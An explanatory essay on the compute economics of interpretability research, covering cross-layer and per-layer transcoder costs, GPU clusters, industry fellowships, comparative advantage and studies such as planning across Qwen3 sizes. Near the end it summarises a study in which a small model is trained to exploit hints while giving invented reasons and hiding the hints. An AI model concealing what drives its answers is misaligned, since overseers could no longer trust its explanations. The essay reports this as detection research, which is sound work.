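### Connected cards, queues and storage

A public cluster helps with CLTs mainly by providing enough connected GPUs in one place. NCSA's *Delta*, a page about the machine that hosts NDIF, lists eight servers with eight 141-gigabyte H200s each. The CLT for Gemma 2 2B would fit on one of these servers with ordinary Adam, and the one for Gemma 2 9B would need at least five servers.

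DeltaAI, a newer machine at the same centre, suits the larger CLT better. NCSA lists 608 GH200s with 96 gigabytes of GPU memory each. The CLT for Gemma 2 9B would fill 50 of them, or about 67 (11% of the machine) if a quarter of the memory stays free for activations. A CLT on Llama 3.1 70B of the size estimated earlier would need more than 900 GH200s, so it wouldn't fit even on the whole machine.

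DeltaAI's network is also fast enough, with a separate 200-gigabit connection for each GPU. For the earlier batch of 8,192 tokens, moving the activations and predictions for the 9B CLT would take about 0.3 seconds, less than half the time needed for the arithmetic.

But an award of GPU-hours doesn't reserve GPUs for a particular week, and a request for 67 GPUs will usually wait longer than a request for one. ACCESS publishes recent waiting times for each of Delta's queues, so a group can check them before choosing between PLTs and a CLT.

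Delta also limits how long each job can run. On 67 GH200s, training the CLT for Gemma 2 9B would take two and a half days at 50% utilisation and 17 days at the observed speed. If the run exceeds the limit, the group has to save its progress, queue again and resume, possibly several times.

With 16-bit weights and 32-bit optimiser averages, each saved checkpoint of the CLT takes up 0.67 terabytes for Gemma 2 2B and 4 terabytes for Gemma 2 9B. ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU (Delta GPU)* gives each user 100 gigabytes of home storage, which is meant for software and scripts. The group therefore needs project storage as well as GPU time. Room for at least two checkpoints would provide a backup if one is damaged.

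PLTs work well with Delta's scheduling rules. Delta lets several users share a server by default, which suits single-GPU jobs that each train one layer. It also has A100 and A40 queues where the system may interrupt a job at any time, which ACCESS recommends only for jobs that save their progress. An interrupted PLT job loses at most the recent work on one layer, whereas interrupting a CLT job stops training for every layer.

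A group with a compute grant also has to do the engineering, which includes splitting the transcoder across servers, keeping the GPUs supplied with activations and noticing when training has gone wrong. If an engineer could double the speed of the code, a 10,000-hour award would cover as much training as a 20,000-hour one. Groups applying for large awards should consider asking for an engineer's salary too, if the scheme allows it.

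### Placements inside laboratories

Some academics get both hardware and expertise by working temporarily with an AI company. For example, Anthropic says Michael Hanna, from the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski developed circuit-tracer as Anthropic Fellows. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had led the company's work on circuit tracing, mentored them. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version.

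The advice that came with the fellowship was probably more valuable than the GPU time. By the earlier estimate, training PLTs for all five Qwen3 models would cost around $2,000 in GPU time per billion tokens. Some university groups could have paid for that, even if the real runs took several times as long. They would have found it much harder to get regular advice from the people who had invented the method, at a time when no public implementation existed.

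The PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B came from a similar arrangement. Zheng Zhao, of the University of Edinburgh, trained them with colleagues at Meta on more GPUs than most university groups could use at once. Zhao and Hanna then adapted circuit-tracer to load them, so researchers with no connection to Meta can now use them.

Collaborations between organisations have had the same effect. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced open CLTs and training code alongside the five-organisation study by Lindsey and colleagues. A team can also build such tools with grant funding, as CLT-Forge's developers did.

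Placements reach only a few people directly, and the company has a large say in what those people work on. The wider field benefits when fellows publish their transcoders and code, as Hanna and Piotrowski did. Even then, someone has to keep the software working as new models appear. Circuit-tracer can now in principle run any model in the Transformers library, but for each new architecture a user has to write a short file specifying where the MLPs are. Someone also has to train the transcoders for each new model.

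## Whether academics study small models by necessity or by comparative advantage

Grants, released transcoders and placements have let some academics study larger models. Whether many others would do so with similar support depends on why they study small ones now. They may lack the compute for larger ones. They may also achieve more with small models, given what companies already do with large ones. Economists call this comparative advantage, and a university group can have it even if a company is better at every kind of study.

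### What comparative advantage means

A group has a comparative advantage in small-model work if it gives up less large-model work per small-model study than others do. Suppose a company lab can do 10 large studies a year or 20 small ones, and a university group can do 1 large study or 10 small ones. Either can also do a mix of the two.

| | Large studies a year | Small studies a year | Large studies given up per small one |
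|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| University | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose a university can complete 10 small studies or 1 large one in a year, and a laboratory can complete 20 small studies or 10 large ones. The university is less productive at both kinds, but it has the comparative advantage in small studies. If each splits its year evenly between the two kinds, together they produce 15 small studies and 5.5 large ones. If the university does only small studies and the laboratory does 5 small ones and spends the rest of its year on large ones, they still produce 15 small studies but 7.5 large ones.

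Whether the university should specialise in small studies also depends on what a large study is worth. The laboratory should choose large studies if each is worth more than 2 small ones. The university should do its one large study a year if that study can reveal more than 10 small ones.

Scarce compute can create a comparative advantage by itself. Suppose a large study takes twice the staff time and ten times the GPU time of a small one. The university has enough staff for 5 large studies or 10 small ones, but its GPUs allow only 1 large study or 10 small ones. It therefore gives up a tenth of a large study for each small one. With unlimited GPUs, it would give up half a large study for each small one, the same as the laboratory, and would have no comparative advantage.

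Necessity and comparative advantage are therefore compatible explanations. To separate them, one has to ask whether a group would move to larger models if compute became cheap. If so, it is working on small ones by necessity; otherwise it has some other reason, such as a lack of engineers. If each large study took the university five times the staff time of a small one, it could complete only 2 large studies a year even with unlimited GPUs, and small studies would remain its comparative advantage.

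This arithmetic shows which division of work would produce the most. Academics also choose topics based on their interests, their training and the jobs they hope to get, so it doesn't explain why a particular researcher chose a topic.

### Researchers who cite compute limits

Some researchers, such as the team with the two-layer chess transcoder, give compute as a reason for a specific choice. Other papers, such as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), say only that CLTs take a lot of compute to train. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse and colleagues point to only a handful of earlier CLT studies and attribute the small number to the difficulty of training CLTs at scale.

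Such remarks are good evidence that CLTs are hard to train, but they don't show which language models the researchers would have studied with more GPUs. They also give little evidence about PLTs, which most groups could train on larger models if they had enough time.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that academics study small models by necessity, because of engineering difficulty as well as limited hardware. They think laboratories with A100s or H100s can study models of up to 70 billion parameters but would find anything larger much harder. Running a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, and researchers must then adapt their experiments to code that splits the model across servers. If this is right, free GPUs alone would not lead many academics to study the largest models.

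### Planning in five sizes of Qwen3

Being forced to study small models matters most if researchers can learn things from large models that they can't learn from small ones. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, an April 2026 paper by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen. They asked whether language models choose a word in advance and adjust the words before it to fit.

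They set two conditions for calling this planning. First, the model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word later (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause the model to produce earlier words that suit the planned one (backward planning). It is not enough that a future word can be predicted from the model's activations, because the model may not use that information.

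Their main test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", the model has to output "an" before the noun. The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 that called for "a" and 105 for "an".

All five Qwen3 models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but their results on "an" depended strongly on size:

| Qwen3 model | When the right article was "an" |
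|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | always chose "a" |
| 4B and 8B | sometimes chose "an", more often at 8B |
| 14B | chose "an" more than 80% of the time |

Lack of knowledge did not fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a similar test, the model had to say how many animals remained after some had left, choosing "is" or "are" before giving the number. Small models usually got the number right even when they got the verb wrong, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

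Hanna and Ameisen then used PLTs to compute attribution graphs. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were already active at the word "is". These features activated others that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an". To find such planning features automatically, the researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the prompt and met one of two criteria. Either the feature directly raised the planned word's probability, or the word appeared in at least five of the ten passages that activated the feature most.

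Four interventions tested whether these features mattered:

1. On prompts the model got right, the researchers set the planning features to zero. The probability of "an" fell.
2. On prompts it got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models.
3. They repeated both changes with randomly chosen active features. Boosting these did not help, and removing them only occasionally did harm.
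4. They changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, so the planning features work largely through later features such as those for saying "an".

The first two interventions made almost no difference when the right answer was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default.

The 4B and 8B models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. When they failed to choose "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The 14B model had many active in both cases, and the two smallest models seldom had any.

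The size a model needs depends on the task. The 8B model already chose perfectly between "is" and "are". In Spanish, where the choice was between "el" and "la", even the 14B model chose "la" correctly less than 60% of the time and had few planning features. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped the planning features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word changed as expected in about 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, and the rate generally rose with model size.

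Rhyming couplets were harder still. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme early and writes the line to lead up to it. Qwen3-14B completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme. Replacing its rhyme features with those for another sound produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. But the rest of the line fitted the new rhyme no better than the original line had, so there was little sign of backward planning. In ordinary prose, boosting a feature for a word such as "night" sometimes led the model to write "in the" before it. Only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs in that test contained the word, made sense and adapted the words before it.

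The study covers only one family of models, and performance within it depends on more than size. The versions without chat training did slightly better on "a" and "an", but never became reliable at choosing "is". The fixed dictionary width is unlikely to explain why the study found few planning features in the smallest model, because that model had the most transcoder features relative to its width. The models' article choices don't depend on the transcoders.

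These results are strong evidence that some findings require larger models, so in the earlier example, one large study can be worth many small ones. A group limited to 1.7 billion parameters would have found almost no planning, and one limited to 14 billion would still have missed the behaviour that Anthropic found in Haiku.

Hanna and Ameisen's experiments are weaker evidence that GPU time keeps academics away from large models. With the PLTs already trained, the experiments took about one day on a single H200 and needed about 3 terabytes of disk space. A 40-gigabyte GPU could run them more slowly. Hanna and Ameisen write that open-source circuit studies of models above 8 billion parameters are still rare, and that studies using transcoder features are even rarer because few large models have open transcoders.

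### Less exciting mechanisms and easy tasks

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the behaviours and mechanisms studied in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. One of their examples is a set of features in Llama 3.2 1B that mark where a clause ends. The model uses them to interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may belong to the first clause or begin the next. This result is useful for linguistics but less relevant to concerns about models that plan or deceive.

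Interpretability research is limited by the tasks it studies as well as by the size of its models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out that many studies examine the prediction of a single token, whereas people use language models to write long passages. A group could move to a much larger model and still study one token at a time.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls a related habit "streetlight interpretability". Researchers have mostly traced circuits for tasks that are simple to define and study, and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. More compute would help only if researchers used it to attempt harder tasks.

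### Repeating experiments and controlling training

The same review also argues for studying small models, comparing them to the fruit flies that biologists study. An ideal model for this purpose would be open, cheap to run and representative of other models, with public training data and several copies trained from different random seeds. Sharkey and colleagues think that the field has not yet agreed on such a model, and that GPT-2 meets only some of the criteria. They also warn that studying only small or toy models could produce methods that fail on realistic ones, and recommend pursuing basic science and practical goals in parallel. The review's contributors come from universities and companies, and its conclusions may not match any one contributor's view.

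The main practical benefit of a small model is that a group can repeat its experiments. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 in 41 H100-hours. It explained 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs, within half a percentage point of their CLT on Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows how many GPT-2 CLTs a group could train with the compute for one larger dictionary, based on the earlier estimates that assume the training speed observed in practice.

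| Larger training run | H100-hours | GPT-2 CLTs for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs, Gemma 2 2B | 210 | 5 |
| CLT, Gemma 2 2B | 1,500 | 37 |
| PLTs, Gemma 2 9B | 2,400 | 59 |
| CLT, Gemma 2 9B | 27,000 | 660 |

With the compute needed to train one CLT on Gemma 2 2B, a group could train CLTs on GPT-2 at seven sparsity levels with five random seeds each. Comparing the runs would let the group separate features that appear every time from those that depend on the seed, which it couldn't do with a single CLT.

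An academic group can also retrain a small language model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested whether interpretability methods can find the quirks in model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. It concluded that the result depends strongly on how the model was trained. Each of the longer training runs took about 16 H100-hours, and the whole project took around 192 H100-hours and 62 A100-hours. Comparing training methods requires many trained models, so each run had to use only a small part of this budget.

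Harrasse and colleagues went further and controlled their models' training data from the start. They trained eight language models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. A ninth was trained without any English. Four models had 4 layers and about 68 million parameters, while the other five had 12 layers and about 178 million.

To see whether different languages share features, they measured how evenly each CLT feature was active across the five languages:

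$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l.$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of the text sequences activating the feature that are in language $l$. The team rescaled $H$ so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and one active equally in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the end. The model with no English showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the shared features don't depend on translating everything into English, and the team could test this only because it controlled the training data.

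The 4-layer models did not show the pattern, so even this finding could only be made in a model above a certain size. Harrasse and colleagues found it again in Llama 3.2 1B but caution that it may not hold for models above 10 billion parameters.

The team reports that training the language models and CLTs took thousands of GPU-hours. PLTs for Gemma 2 9B would need roughly as many at the observed speed, so the team probably had enough GPU time to study a larger model. It seems to have preferred small models because it could control their training, which suggests comparative advantage. But necessity also affected the project, since limited memory forced the team to use a narrow dictionary for Llama.

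### Checking a CLT against a known circuit

Researchers can also check new methods against earlier findings on a small model. In 2023, Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The model has to choose a later year, and they found MLP neurons that suppress numbers below the starting year and promote numbers above it. Dunefsky and colleagues later analysed the same behaviour with PLTs.

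Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the analysis with a CLT. The company trained the CLT on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features in each of GPT-2's 12 layers, and computed an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. It then took the 16 features with the strongest effect on each of the ten most likely answers.

To compare these features with the neurons found in 2023, Goodfire calculated how much each one promoted every possible end year $t$:

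$$\text{effect}(f,t) = a_f \Big(\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \mathbf{w}_f^{\ell \to \ell'}\Big) \cdot \mathbf{u}_t.$$

The feature's activation is $a_f$, and the sum is over its decoder vectors for its own layer $\ell$ and all later layers. GPT-2 uses the vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ to turn its final activations into a score for year $t$. Goodfire repeated the calculation for about 100 starting years.

The CLT found many relevant features without the custom experiments the original study needed. One was most active just before the larger years in a list of dates, and even responded to a date in Roman numerals. But its effect on the output hardly depended on the starting year, so it wrongly promoted 62 even when the war had begun in 90.

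Other features covered only part of the task. One affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. Another feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A more puzzling feature promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire concluded that the CLT had recovered much of the known behaviour, but less tidily, with some features that resembled lookup tables for particular years. Part of the difference may come from choosing all the features from a single prompt. The formula also handles one feature at a time, and researchers designed it for the model's own neurons, not for a CLT. Without the earlier study, Goodfire would have had much less reason to suspect that its features gave an incomplete picture.

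In the XOR experiment described earlier, from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the researchers could check their results against an even clearer answer because they had set the network's weights themselves. The experiment needed almost no compute, but it revealed a weakness in a method that can take thousands of GPU-hours to apply.

### Predicting large models from small ones

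Small models would be more valuable to study if their results predicted those of large ones, and there is some evidence that they can. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the circuits for two-step factual questions in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, a far more capable model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested prediction more directly, using models with interpretable concepts built into their design. The researchers trained models over a thousandfold range of compute and extrapolated the trends to a model with 8 billion parameters. They predicted its loss, a measure of its next-token errors, to within 0.11 nats. For the interpretability scores, they report only that the predictions stayed within the scores' natural ranges, which is a much weaker test. These models also differ from those researchers usually study with transcoders.

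Extrapolation is harder when an ability first appears at a particular size. The two smallest Qwen3 models chose "a" every time, so a group that tested only those two would have seen no trend. A group that also tested the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters would have seen the ability begin to develop. This suggests that academics could learn a lot from a series of modestly sized models, as long as some are large enough to show the ability.

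### Negative results

Academics may be freer to publish results that make a method look bad, because a university has no product to protect. But companies and their partners publish such results too. For example, *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports evidence that circuits from one promising kind of language model don't reflect the model's true computation.

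Lindsey and colleagues, most of whom worked outside universities, also reported a failed attempt to improve GPT-2 transcoders by fine-tuning them to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The predictions got closer, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

These examples show that companies also publish negative results, so the freedom to publish them is a weaker argument for academics' comparative advantage than the ability to repeat experiments. Academics may still be freer, since nobody outside the companies can count the negative results they keep private.

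### What researchers do when they have a choice

Researchers with plenty of compute still use small models. Goodfire chose GPT-2 for its CLT because other researchers had already worked out much of the circuit. By the dense formula, training it would take about 1 H100-hour at 50% utilisation, or 8 at the observed speed, and the CLT would fit on a single 80-gigabyte card.

Anthropic has gone much smaller. In its Transformer Circuits Thread, the company studied how transcoders can misrepresent a computation by using a one-layer network that calculates absolute values. Two neurons are enough for this:

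$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Google's decision to train CLTs only for Gemma 3 models of up to 1 billion parameters is a less clear example, because even Google would have needed far more compute to train them for larger models.

Goodfire and Anthropic have studied small models, so a lack of compute isn't the only reason to do so. But their work doesn't show that academics would stay with small models if they had a choice. Anthropic can use small models to support its work on large ones, for example by finding a problem in a toy network and then looking for it in Claude, while many academics use small models as a substitute for large ones.

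Looking at how academics' work changes after they gain resources comes closer to the test set out at the beginning. Hanna went from GPT-2 in 2023 to models of up to 14 billion parameters during the Anthropic fellowship, and Zhao worked on an 8-billion-parameter model with colleagues at Meta. Both cases are what one would expect if a lack of resources had kept these researchers on smaller models.

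But two people are a very small sample, their placements provided expertise as well as GPUs, and better open models had appeared in the meantime. People who apply to work with an AI company may already be unusually interested in large models. Hanna also kept using small models, since the planning study depended on comparing five sizes.

Researchers can also choose a model because transcoders for it are already available. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned the hints. They used Google's released CLTs to look for signs of the hidden behaviour. Their model is the largest Gemma 3 size for which Google released CLTs, which is consistent with researchers choosing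 models that have released transcoders. It is also a convenient size for reinforcement learning, so they might have chosen it anyway.

The release of PLTs for Qwen3-14B should have encouraged a move to larger models, because it removed the most compute-intensive step. Yet in April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen still described open studies of circuits in models above 8 billion parameters as rare. Either many researchers preferred smaller models, or they had not had time to switch, or they still lacked the GPU memory, disk space and engineering help to do so. Counting the academic studies that use those PLTs over the next year or two would help distinguish these explanations, especially alongside a count of the groups that had suitable GPUs but chose a smaller model anyway.
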